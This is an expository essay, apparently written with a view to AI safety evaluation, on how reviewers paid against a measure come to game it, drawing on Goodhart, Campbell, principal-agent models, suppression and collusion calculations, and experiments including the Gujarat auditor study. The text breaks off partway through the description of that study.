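# How reviewers paid against a measure come to game it: theory, evidence, and what it implies for evaluating AI safety

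## What it means to pay a reviewer against a measure

A reviewer's job is to judge the work or condition of someone or something else and report on it. Factory inspectors, auditors and patent examiners are reviewers, and so are AI evaluators, who work inside or outside an AI company and test an AI system or the company's safety practices. Whoever pays a reviewer usually wants some sign of what the money buys, so they often make part of the pay depend on a measure, such as the number of cases closed or faults found. Research on how people respond to such pay is much older than AI and comes from several disciplines. *Performance gaming* (Benaine, 2020), a systematic review, found 51 relevant empirical studies from 1990 to 2019. The studies from public administration were mostly about how the payment system works, while those from psychology and economics were mostly about the individual.

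The measure is the number on which pay depends. The underlying goal is what the payer wants and the measure only stands for, such as safe factories, sound accounts, or AI systems that do not help people make poisons. Performance pay means any pay, bonus, contract renewal or penalty that depends on a measure, so the term covers a consultancy that expects to lose a client after a harsh report as well as a clerk on piece rates. Gaming means improving the measure in ways that do not serve the underlying goal, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in English health care, defines gaming in nearly the same way, as "hitting the target and missing the point" or letting performance slide where no target applies.

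A measure can also stop tracking its goal when nobody games it. Suppose a firm ranks a hundred inspectors by the faults they found last month and promotes the top five. Some of the five are good at the job and some happened to visit bad factories, so their numbers will probably fall next month. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect regressional. Because the measure equals the goal plus noise, selecting high scores also selects high noise. They distinguish it from cases where extreme scores lie outside the range in which the old relationship held, where the payer's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, or where another person with different aims breaks it. They call this last kind adversarial, and it includes gaming. A measure that no longer tracks its goal is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that someone has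 been gaming it.

### Where the idea comes from

In a 1956 management journal article, V. F. Ridgway collected cases in which measuring work had made it worse. *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, Martin's summary of the article, describes employment-office interviewers whose managers counted interviews, and who rushed their interviews and placed few applicants. Investigators in a law enforcement agency, who had a quota of eight cases a month, picked quick cases near the end of the month and left more urgent ones waiting. Ridgway thought measures were useful but objected that managers relied on them without knowing their effects. He doubted that using several measures, or one weighted composite, would solve the problem. Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" blamed the payer. Kerr argued that organisations often reward one behaviour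 while hoping for another, and that people sensibly do what is rewarded. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for publications. In another of his cases the reviewer is a doctor, who risks little by declaring a healthy patient sick but risks a lawsuit by declaring a sick patient healthy, so the rewards favour finding illness.

The two most quoted "laws" also date from the 1970s, and both were more modest than their reputation suggests. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about money supply. Central banks had targeted the monetary aggregates that had tracked national income best, and those relationships then broke down worst. At a Sydney conference in 1975, he remarked that a pattern seen in past statistics tends to give way "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based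 on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997. The psychologist Donald Campbell was writing about people and institutions. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He said this held for the United States at least, called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", and named indicators that seemed fairly immune, including the census and the cost-of-living index.

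### When the report is itself the measurement

Most of the classic stories are about workers whose output someone else can inspect. In the Soviet story that Campbell retells, a nail factory with a target in tonnes makes only its largest nails, and one with a target for the number of nails makes only its smallest. The planners' figures look fine, but any builder who opens a crate can see what has happened.

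A reviewer paid against a measure also produces the measured figure. Campbell's example is the police clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that a force solves. If citizens in a district report 100 burglaries and detectives solve 30, the rate is 30 per cent. If the officers at the desk never write down 40 of the unsolved burglaries, the rate becomes 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent, although the police have caught no more burglars. Campbell notes that such evasions are hard to check "since there is no independent record of the complaints", so leaving out complaints also removes the evidence that the rate is inflated.

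False alarms are easier for a supervisor to catch than omissions. Suppose a reader is hired to go through 1,000 answers that an AI system gave to its users and flag the harmful ones, such as workable instructions for making a poison. Twenty are harmful, but the reader flags only 5 of them. A supervisor can check those 5 flags for false alarms in minutes. The 15 missed answers are among the 995 without a flag, and in the record they look the same as answers that somebody read carefully and found harmless. A supervisor who rereads 50 of the 995 at random will come across fewer than one missed answer on average, and nearly half the time will come across none.

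Because the AI system's answers stay on file, someone can do a back-check months later, which here means a second, independent inspection of a sample of cases that a reviewer has already judged. By contrast, if a factory inspector overlooks a blocked fire exit, there is nothing to re-inspect once somebody has moved the boxes. A back-check is also useful only if the payer wants to know what it finds. Goodhart observes that authorities that have set a target often want to show success, and may hold back from intervening when they see the people they regulate manipulating the outcome. Bevan and Hood describe the same reluctance among Soviet supervisors, who were accountable for the same figures as the enterprises beneath them and so went along with the gaming.

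### Four ways to pay the reader

An employer could pay this reader for each answer reviewed, for each problem found, for a low count of problems, or for agreement with a reference answer. The table compares three kinds of reader, using invented rates. The careful one spends half a minute on each answer, or more than eight hours on the batch. The other two finish in a few minutes.

| Reader's behaviour | 10 cents per answer reviewed | $5 per flag | $100, less $5 per flag (never below zero) | 10 cents per match with the correct label |
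|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully; flags 18 of the 20 harmful answers and nothing else | $100 | $90 | $10 | $99.80 |
| Passes everything unread | $100 | $0 | $100 | $98 |
| Flags everything unread | $100 | $5,000 | $0 | $2 |

Paying reviewers per answer rewards speed. This suits an employer with a backlog, and it gives the reviewer no direct stake in the verdict, which is an advantage. But a reviewer who takes the time to check three pages of chemistry earns less. If each flag also requires a written reason, passing an answer is quicker than flagging it, so the reviewer tends to pass more answers. Ridgway's interviewers worked under this kind of rule.

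A reader paid per problem found has a reason to search and to give a suspicious answer a second look, but also to flag that answer when the second look finds little. The employer can respond by paying only for flags that a second reader confirms, which cuts the indiscriminate flagger's earnings from $5,000 to $100. That is still $10 more than the careful reader earns, so the employer also has to penalize false flags. Even then, the reader does best to hunt for problems that are plentiful and easy to confirm, such as crude insults, and to ignore subtle errors in drug doses. Police work offers a similar real case. Waegel (1981), in *Case Routinization in Investigative Police Work*, spent nine months observing a city detective division where detectives felt they needed two or three arrests a week to improve their chances of keeping their posts.

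A bonus for a low count of problems can make sense for someone who can prevent them. A factory manager with a bonus for few accidents, for example, may fit a guard to a machine. But the reader cannot change what the AI system wrote, only decide whether to flag it, and so can earn more only by reporting fewer problems. A client who renews contracts only after reassuring reports creates the same incentive, even if no one writes it down. Campbell cites studies which found that the main effect of President Nixon's well-publicised crackdown on crime was on the statistics, as police left crimes unrecorded or moved them into less serious categories.

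An employer could instead pay for agreement with a reference answer, which rewards being right, but careful reading would add little to the pay because harmful answers are rare. In the table, the reader who passes everything matches the correct label 98 per cent of the time, and eight hours of careful reading earns an extra $1.80. Employers can address this with gold questions, which are items with a known answer mixed into a rater's work to test its quality, provided that enough of them are harmful and that they look like the rest. A reader who learns to spot them will take care over those and skim everything else. Something similar happened in Texarkana, where a school programme paid teaching contractors by their pupils' gains on a test. Campbell reports that the contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test and that an outside evaluator discovered this.

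When nobody knows the right answer, reviewers are often measured against one another and paid a bonus for agreeing. This encourages each reviewer to predict what the others will say. If four reviewers think a paragraph is harmless and the fifth, a trained chemist, recognizes it as a recipe for something dangerous, the chemist loses the bonus by flagging it.

### The forms that gaming takes

Effort diversion means moving real work from unmeasured tasks to measured ones. One large English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Bevan and Hood, drawing on a parliamentary report, say that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The reported waiting times could still have been accurate. van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, use an older term,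 tunnel vision, for the focus on measured things that leads to such choices. The reader of AI answers has tunnel vision if they only glance at the medical answers because the employer tracks only flags about weapons.

A reviewer can game a measure by choosing easy cases, even if every judgement they make is correct. Employment offices rated on placements concentrated on the people who were easiest to place, which Campbell calls "creaming", and van Thiel and Leeuw cite Belgian welfare services that chose easy clients over difficult ones. A reviewer who can pick answers from a queue will take the short ones in plain English. The unread answers may well then contain a disproportionate share of the harm, because they are not a random sample.

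A threshold effect is an unnatural cluster of results just on the rewarded side of a cut-off. English ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit, and Bevan and Hood show that such records spike at eight minutes, where accurate records would tail off gradually. Clusters can also have innocent causes, because a target pushes slow services to speed up and lets fast ones slow down, and both move results towards the cut-off. If an AI company counts as incidents only answers that score 7 or more out of 10 for severity, a cluster of sixes is a good reason to reread those answers, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer marked them down to keep them below the cut-off.

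Reclassification means changing how something is labelled without changing the thing itself. Some English hospitals had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, so they put trolleys in hallways and called them "beds". Smith (1995), in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, distinguishes such "creative" reporting from fraud. Creative reporting is possible wherever the rules leave some discretion over how to record an event, while he thought fraud was a particular danger where outside audit is limited. A reviewer has discretion over how to apply words like "harmful", and calling a borderline answer "unhelpful in tone" instead may be a fair judgement.

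Suppression means knowing of a problem and not recording it, or recording it as something milder. Whether it happened depends on what the reviewer knew, which a spreadsheet doesn't show. Falsification goes further by recording something that never happened, such as a tick on an answer the reviewer never opened. Campbell gives a police example from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which raised the police clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars had not committed the crimes they confessed to.

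Only suppression and falsification are dishonest by definition. A person can divert effort, pick easy cases or apply a label generously in good faith, often because the payer's target seems to require it. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* reports Ridgway's point that people are likely to read even figures collected purely for information as defining what matters in a job. The same wrong figure can also result from either dishonesty or an honest mistake. Auditors found that nine English hospital organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The causes ranged from junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure to what looked like deliberate manipulation.

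Bevan and Hood sort people by motive. Some volunteer their failures to the authorities. Some do not volunteer them but will not doctor the data either. Others share the payer's goals but game the target when they have a reason and an opportunity. A few reject those goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. The worry is that honest staff will start gaming as they discover how they lose out by not doing so.

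A payer who sees only that a target has been met cannot tell whether all is well, whether unmeasured work has suffered, whether staff have met the letter of the target but defeated its purpose, or whether someone has falsified the data. For example, by March 2003 English hospitals reported virtually no patients waiting more than a year for admission, against 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which had England's system of published ratings and sanctions. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of England's improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the figures, many of which came from the organisations being assessed.

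## What economic theory predicts

A payer who cannot tell whether a better figure reflects better work can still consider beforehand how people are likely to respond to a given kind of pay. Economists do this with principal-agent models, in which a principal pays an agent who knows more about the work than the principal does. *Does Performance Monitoring Work?* (Burgess, Propper and Wilson, 2002) gives the example of a tax inspector, who knows better than taxpayers do whether a case needs investigating. The principal and agent in these models each act in their own interest, and the economist works out which contract leaves them best off in total.

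The early models gave the agent a single task. Paying by results gets more effort out of the agent, but it also ties the agent's income to luck, and people who dislike risk want extra pay for bearing it. So the noisier the measure, the smaller the bonus should be. In the simplest case, the best bonus for each unit of measured output is

b = v / (1 + r·c·σ²)

where v is the value to the payer of one more unit of effort, r is the agent's dislike of risk, c is the rate at which extra effort becomes more costly to the agent, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If v is 1 and r·c·σ² is also 1, the payer should hand over half the value of each extra unit. If the variance triples, the share falls to a quarter.

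This prediction has found little support. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, describes the standard test, which is whether incentive pay is lower in more uncertain settings. Studies of executive pay, sharecropping and franchising have not confirmed that it is, and some suggest the opposite. The one-task models also do not explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and staff who would respond to a bonus.

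### Several tasks, only some of them measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an agent who has more than one task. Their leading example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers also encourage curiosity and help pupils write and speak well, but the tests do not measure these things. A bonus for test scores makes teachers work harder, but it also leads them to spend less time on what the tests miss, because they could earn money by using that time to raise scores. This shift is called effort diversion.

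Holmström and Milgrom's most extreme result is about a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can easily measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless unless the builder puts some time into these unmeasured things, and the builder cares only about total hours, not how they are divided. If the contract rewards finishing on time, the builder puts every hour into that. On a fixed fee, the builder is willing to divide the hours as the homeowner asks. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

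The case for removing the bonus depends on people doing some work without it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers may enjoy their work up to a limit, and need extra incentives only to go beyond it. A reviewer who would do nothing on a fixed salary would stop working if the bonus were removed.

### A worked example

Most jobs are less extreme than the builder's. Take again the reader who checks an AI system's answers for harm. The reader can put in effort a1, which goes into getting through more answers and which the employer measures, and effort a2, which goes into care and which nobody measures. The cost of this effort to the reader is

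½(a1² + a2²) + 0.5·a1·a2

The squared terms mean that each kind of effort gets harder the more of it the reader does. The last term means that the two compete, so a reader who is already rushing finds it harder to be careful. Even without a bonus, the reader values each unit of either effort at 1, out of interest or conscience. The employer values a unit of care three times as much as a unit of speed, so the reader's work is worth a1 + 3·a2 to the employer.

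The reader keeps adding each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. One more unit of a1 costs a1 + 0.5·a2 and brings in 1 plus the bonus b. One more unit of a2 costs a2 + 0.5·a1 and brings in 1. So the reader's choice satisfies two equations:

a1 + 0.5·a2 = 1 + b

a2 + 0.5·a1 = 1

The second equation gives a2 = 1 − 0.5·a1. Substituting that into the first gives 0.75·a1 = 0.5 + b, so a1 = (0.5 + b)/0.75. With no bonus, a1 and a2 are both 0.67, and the employer's value is 0.67 + 3 × 0.67, or 2.67. A bonus of 0.5 raises a1 to 1.33 and lowers a2 to 0.33. A bonus of 1 raises a1 to 2 and lowers a2, the effort spent on care, to zero.

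| Bonus on a1 | Measured effort a1 | Care a2 | Total effort | Employer's value before paying the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The reader works harder at every step, and the employer gets less. The number of answers has tripled, so anyone looking only at that number would think the bonus was a great success.

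Each extra unit of bonus adds 1.33 to a1 and takes 0.67 from a2, so the bonus lowers the employer's value only if a unit of care is worth more than twice a unit of measured effort. If care were worth 1.5 instead of 3, a bonus of 1 would raise the value from 1.67 to 2. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives the same test. With care worth 3, the formula gives a negative bonus, which is a charge for each unit of a1. But a reader who faced such a charge could stop logging some of the answers. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that where agents can lower their measured performance without loss to themselves, the best bonus can be zero even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

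When measured and unmeasured work help each other, the best bonus under the formula is larger. An inspector who has to open a machine to count its safety guards also sees the wiring, so paying for each machine opened may improve the inspection of both the guards and the wiring.

### What an employer can do besides cutting the bonus

The trouble comes from putting measured and unmeasured tasks in the same job, so one remedy is to separate them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two identical workers, the employer does best to give one worker the most easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other worker the rest, with weaker incentives. A firm could pay one person by the number of fire extinguishers checked and put another on a salary to look for unexpected hazards. But Holmstrom and Milgrom note that speed and attention to detail may be impossible to separate. The reader in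 the example has this problem, because quantity and care are both aspects of reading the same answers.

Employers can also restrict workers' other activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a salesperson on commission can have more freedom to run private errands than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work. On this view, the rigid rules of bureaucracies are a sensible response to work that is hard to measure and reward. A rule that inspectors may not sell advice on the side has a similar rationale.

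An employer who can measure care occasionally, at some expense, could also leave the reader unsure which kind of effort will earn the bonus. Suppose that in the worked example the employer promises a bonus of 1 on either quantity or care, and tosses a coin after the work is done to decide which. Each kind of effort now has an expected bonus of 0.5, so the right-hand side of both equations becomes 1.5. The reader chooses 1 unit of each, and the employer's value rises to 4. But the reader's pay now depends on a coin toss, and people who dislike risk will want compensation for that.

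Some evidence on the contracts that firms choose fits the multitask model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, where how hard it was to measure an individual's sales best predicted whether a firm used its own employees instead of independent representatives. They also compare fast-food franchisees, who keep at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties, with the managers of company-owned restaurants, who typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. They argue that a manager with a strong bonus would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that somebody else owns. But these patterns in contracts don't show that a bonus caused anyone to neglect part of their job.

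### Distortion matters as well as noise

Employers often choose a measure because it is precise or has tracked the goal in the past. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) separates two properties of a measure, risk and distortion. Risk is noise in the measure. Distortion is the gap between what raises the measure and what raises the goal, and it can be large even when the measure is free of noise.

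Suppose an inspector can test machinery or check warning labels. A unit of effort is worth 3 to the payer if spent on machinery and 1 if spent on labels, but it turns up 1 fault on machinery and 3 on labels. The payer offers a bonus of b for each fault recorded. For simplicity, assume that the cost of each kind of effort is half its square, that effort on one task doesn't raise the cost of effort on the other, and that the inspector does nothing without a bonus. The inspector then puts b units into machinery and 3b into labels. The payer's value is 3b + 3b = 6b and the inspector's cost is ½(b² + 9b²) = 5b². The joint gain, value minus cost, is highest at a bonus of 0.6, where it is 1.8. If the payer could dictate the inspector's effort, the best choice would be 3 units on machinery and 1 on labels, for a gain of 5. Paying by the fault count therefore achieves only 36 per cent of the possible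 gain, even though the count is perfectly accurate.

Now suppose the payer uses the accident record over the following year, which rises and falls with luck but responds to the two kinds of effort in the right proportions, 3 to 1. Even if there is so much noise that compensating the inspector for risk halves the possible gain, 2.5 is left, which is still better than 1.8. The fault count looks like the better measure in a spreadsheet, and the accident record is the better one to pay on. (The example assumes that nobody can tamper with the accident record.)

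How well a measure has tracked an outcome in the past is a poor guide to how much it will distort effort once people are paid on it. Badly run factories may have both missing labels and dangerous machines, so the number of missing labels may predict accidents well as long as nobody is paid to find them. Once inspectors get a bonus for finding them, the distortion depends on how they can raise the count, and they can do that by checking labels. Baker uses this idea to explain why a school system may test its pupils and find the scores informative, yet not use them to motivate teachers, who would start teaching to the test. The idea also helps explain the pattern Goodhart described in monetary policy.

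In an earlier version of the model, from 1992, the agent learns something about the circumstances that the payer cannot see and adjusts effort accordingly. For example, an inspector who arrives at a factory can often tell whether it has many small faults that are quick to write up. An inspector paid per fault will work hard in a factory that does, and put little effort into one with a single serious, hidden defect. The payer should therefore offer a weaker bonus than the one-task models imply, even if every recorded fault is real.

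Agents may also raise the measure without doing the work it stands for. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the manipulation of accounting figures, and note that if manipulation wastes resources, the payer must weigh that waste against the real effort the bonus induces. Under certain assumptions about the cost of manipulation, the best bonus is identical to the one in their model with noise.

### When hiding a problem pays

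A simpler calculation applies to a reviewer who has already found a problem and is deciding whether to write it down. Suppose the reviewer gets a bonus B for reporting no problems. Recording the problem means losing B. Hiding it means keeping B, unless somebody finds out, which happens with probability q. A reviewer who is caught loses the bonus and also pays a further penalty F, such as a fine or lost work. Compared with reporting honestly, the expected gain from suppression is

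(1 − q)·B − q·F

A reviewer gains on average by hiding a problem when q, the chance of being caught, is below B/(B + F), where B is the bonus and F is the penalty on top of losing it. With a bonus of $1,000 and a further penalty of $4,000, the break-even chance is 1,000/5,000, or 20 per cent. If the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, the reviewer gains an average of $900 − $400 = $500 by hiding the problem, but at 30 per cent the reviewer loses an average of $500.

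The payer can raise q with back-checks. Suppose the checkers pick each case independently with probability s, and always recognise a problem when they see one. They miss a single hidden problem with probability 1 − s, and they miss all of k hidden problems with probability (1 − s)^k. To catch at least one of them 20 per cent of the time, the payer needs

1 − (1 − s)^k = 0.2

For one hidden problem, s is 20 per cent. It falls to about 7 per cent for three and about 2 per cent for ten.

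Checking is therefore less likely to deter readers of AI answers from hiding rare, serious problems. A reader who hides crude insults will probably have to hide dozens of them, and would lose money on average even if checking were light. Someone who finds one workable recipe for a poison has only that to hide. At a checking rate of 7.2 per cent, just enough to deter a reader from hiding three problems, hiding one still gains about $640 on average.

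Serious problems may also be harder to recognise, which makes suppression harder to deter. If checkers spot only half of the serious problems they see, they must sample 40 per cent of cases to deter a single suppression. The reviewer may also have more to lose by reporting a serious problem. If a harsh report would cost an outside firm a renewal worth $100,000 in profit, and the further penalty is still $4,000, the firm breaks even on suppression at a 96 per cent chance of being caught.

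The payer can also change the penalty or the bonus. With a 2 per cent checking rate, deterring a single suppression takes either a further penalty of $49,000 or a cut in the bonus to about $80. Cutting the bonus is cheaper and has fewer side effects. A back-check often can't show whether the reviewer hid a problem or missed it, so a very large penalty also threatens honest people, who may protect themselves by flagging everything or refusing the job.

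The payer could instead aim the checks at cases where a serious problem is most likely, but this requires information that doesn't come from the reviewer. Burgess and colleagues similarly suggest basing police targets on the British Crime Survey, because officers can't manipulate its figures.

The calculation also suggests that gaming would be concentrated around the cutoff for the bonus. If the bonus goes to anyone who reports fewer than three problems, a reviewer who has found one can report it and still collect the money. A reviewer who has found exactly three has to hide only one to qualify. This would create a threshold effect, with too many reports of two problems and too few of three.

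### Collusion between the supervisor and the supervised

So far the payer has rewarded silence, usually by accident, but the person under review can also reward it. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this in 1986 with three parties: a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent and sometimes finds nothing, and can conceal evidence but not forge it. Since "I found nothing" is sometimes true, the principal can't treat it as proof of a cover-up. The agent gains if the principal stays ignorant, and can share that gain with the supervisor.

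The principal can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least as much for evidence as the agent's bribe would be worth to the supervisor. Suppose a factory owner would have to spend $10,000 to fix a fire exit if an inspector reported it. The owner would pay up to $10,000 for silence, but secret favours are inefficient, so suppose each dollar is worth only 60 cents to the inspector. The principal then has to offer at least $6,000 for a documented finding. The principal can also reduce what the agent gains from silence, for example by lowering the fine, but a lower fine deters the factory owner less.

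Rewarding findings works in this model because the supervisor can't invent them. If nobody can verify the evidence, the same reward encourages the supervisor to fabricate findings, or to threaten to. Later models show that the principal can still benefit from such a supervisor if the supervisor's information is accurate enough and side payments lose some of their value when transferred.

In Tirole's model, the supervisor looks first and then decides whether to hide the result. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add the possibility that the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to look. They find that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. That condition does not hold where a search is slow and expensive and usually finds nothing. An investigation into suppressed findings will also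 miss this kind of collusion, because a supervisor who never looked has no findings to suppress.

The side payment could be a promise of more work, a job offer or continued access to the site instead of cash. When the company under review hires and pays the reviewer itself, it doesn't need a secret payment, because it can openly reward a mild report by renewing the contract. Tirole's remedy relies on a separate principal who wants to hear bad news and can outbid the agent, and in this case there may be no such principal.

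### Predictions that evidence can test

The models lead to several predictions about reviewers:

- When pay depends on a measure, the measure improves and unmeasured work that competes for the same time gets worse. If the two kinds of work help each other, both should improve.
- A measure loses its connection with the underlying goal after pay is attached to it, mainly where reviewers can move the measure without serving the goal. Figures that reviewers cannot influence should hold up.
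- Results pile up on the rewarded side of a cut-off, and the pile moves or disappears when the payer moves or removes the cut-off.
- Suppression increases with the bonus for a low count and decreases with the penalty and the chance of a back-check. At a given rate of random checks, reviewers with a single problem to hide are the hardest to deter.
- Reviewers report fewer problems when the party under review chooses and pays them. Changing who pays should change the reports, which is something that an experiment with auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat was able to try.

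The theory's predictions are hard to test. To see whether unmeasured work got worse, a researcher needs a measure of it that the payer did not use. A fall in reported problems is also hard to interpret without an independent record of the problems.

### What the models leave out

The suppression calculation leaves out professional norms, but they are easy to add. If lying about a finding feels as bad to a reviewer as losing an amount m of money, the reviewer will hide the finding only when the expected gain is more than m. In the example above, a reviewer whose m is $500 would hide the single problem that was worth $640, but one whose m is $700 would not. The theory can't predict how many reviewers are of each kind. Burgess and colleagues reviewed performance monitoring in British public services outside health care and found that gaming seemed common, but also that staff cared about more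 than their bonuses.

The worked example includes loyalty to the goal, as the value of 1 that the reader places on each kind of effort, but treats it as fixed. The social policy scholar Julian Le Grand, whose work Burgess and colleagues discuss, argued that strong financial rewards might turn public-spirited "knights" into self-interested "knaves". If a bonus of 0.5 also cut the value the reader places on care from 1 to 0.8, care would fall to 0.07 and the employer's value would be 1.67 instead of the 2.33 in the table.

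Employers can also choose whom to hire. A reader who values care at 1.5 and gets no bonus produces a value of 4.33, well above anything in the table. The political scientist James Q. Wilson reached a similar conclusion about organisations where managers can observe neither what staff do nor the results. He put much police work in this group, and thought managers could do no better than recruit well, create an atmosphere in which people do good work, and respond to complaints. A large bonus for low counts may also attract recruits who don't mind producing them.

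Concern for reputation could make reviewers stricter or more lenient, depending on who hires them. Burgess and colleagues note that a performance figure can influence managers even when no money depends on it, because a good figure helps them get their next job. An auditor known for strictness may win work from investors who want the truth but lose work from companies that would prefer a lenient audit.

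Most of these models also have a single principal with a clear goal. The economist Avinash Dixit stressed that public officials often answer to several groups with different goals, including users, taxpayers, politicians and professional bodies. He thought this made strong financial incentives less suitable for them than for people with fewer and better-defined tasks.

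## Experiments on pay and honest reporting

Experiments can supply the independent record needed to test these predictions. They can also rule out the possibility that dishonest people chose the jobs with the biggest bonuses, because researchers assign the pay rules at random. Some experiments paid students a few dollars, while others studied auditors, tax collectors and bank staff.

### Students who marked their own work

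Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 undergraduates one minute to make as many words as they could from seven letters, in each of seven rounds with new letters. They told 57 students to do their best and gave 44 a goal of nine words a round, which only about a tenth of participants in a pilot study had reached. Both groups received a flat $10. The other 53 had the same nine-word goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

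The students then checked their own words, with a dictionary and plenty of time, and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine words. Those on $2 a round paid themselves from an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills. Everyone put the workbook and the answer sheet into separate sealed boxes, so nobody seemed able to compare them. But the final round had used a different set of letters for each student, which let the researchers match the claims to the work without learning any names.

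| | Do your best, flat $10 | Goal of nine, flat $10 | Goal of nine, $2 per round met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Students who falsely claimed nine words at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words | 15% | 34% | 48% |

Some of these false claims must have been honest miscounts. To see how many, the researchers looked at the opposite error, in which students had made nine words but said they had not. The two errors were about equally common in the do-your-best group. In the groups with a goal, false claims of success were clearly more common, a difference that carelessness does not explain.

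The money itself may have added little, because the difference between the paid and unpaid goals was small enough to be chance. The evidence that an unpaid goal leads to false claims is also fairly weak. The difference between 10.5 and 22.7 per cent is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that a goal can't make people more honest. The evidence for a difference between the paid goal and no goal is much stronger. The students with goals also produced more words, but this too could have been chance, although the one-minute limit left them little room to work harder.

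Students who lied in some rounds and not others tended to lie when they were closer to the goal. They averaged 7.46 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.00 in the rounds they reported accurately. Money and the risk of being caught can't alone explain this difference, because a student on the paid goal gained $2 by claiming nine words whether the true number was eight or three, and had no more reason to fear discovery with three. Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted the pattern, reasoning that small lies are easier to justify to oneself and that a near miss hurts more. So a threshold effect can arise from conscience, as well as from the fact that some reviewers need to hide only one problem to reach the threshold. The students also seemed to want a justification for taking money, since only one of them took a dollar without first claiming to have earned it.

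Because two of the groups had no performance pay, that experiment can't show whether a cut-off leads to more lying than other kinds of performance pay. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* (Cadsby, Song and Tapon, 2010) compared three kinds, again with a word game: a bonus for reaching a target, a fixed amount for each word, and a bonus for doing better than others. Participants produced similar numbers of words under all three. But they cheated significantly more under the target, whether cheating is measured by the number of false words, rounds with a false claim or people who made one. In this game, then, an employer could have had less lying with about the same output by replacing the target with either of the other schemes. Fei Song, one of the researchers, told the trade magazine EHS Today that narrowly missing a target tempts people to cheat, and that employers need checks because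 misreporting can happen under any scheme.

People can also serve a measure at the expense of the goal without lying, if they stop noticing that the two are different. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) call this surrogation in *Lost in translation*. A hotel manager whose bonus depends on a guest survey may come to think of the survey score as guest satisfaction, and see nothing wrong with asking only cheerful guests to fill it in. Two experiments supported their prediction that managers tend to surrogate, but less so when their pay depends on several measures of the same goal. This supports using several measures, which Ridgway had doubted would help. The threat of a back-check would probably do little against surrogation, because a reviewer who believes that a clean report means a safe factory doesn't expect to be caught doing anything wrong.

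Experiments in which students play for a few dollars can show that a goal or a cut-off changes what people report, because the students were assigned to conditions at random. The percentages don't carry over to a profession. An auditor stands to gain far more than $14 from a false report, but could also lose a licence or a reputation, and may worry about people downstream of a polluting factory, whereas a student who falsely claims a ninth word harms nobody. Schweitzer and colleagues also note that they took particular care to make the students feel anonymous, and that goals may not increase lying where other people can see the work.

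### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a much closer test of the theory, carried out over two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a scheme set up by the Gujarat High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit each year. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent their report to both the plant and the regulator.

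The formal safeguards were strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors whose reports proved inaccurate, and could close a plant or cut off its electricity. But a plant that expected a bad report could look for a more lenient auditor. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to act on and gave them little more than a formal review.

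All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
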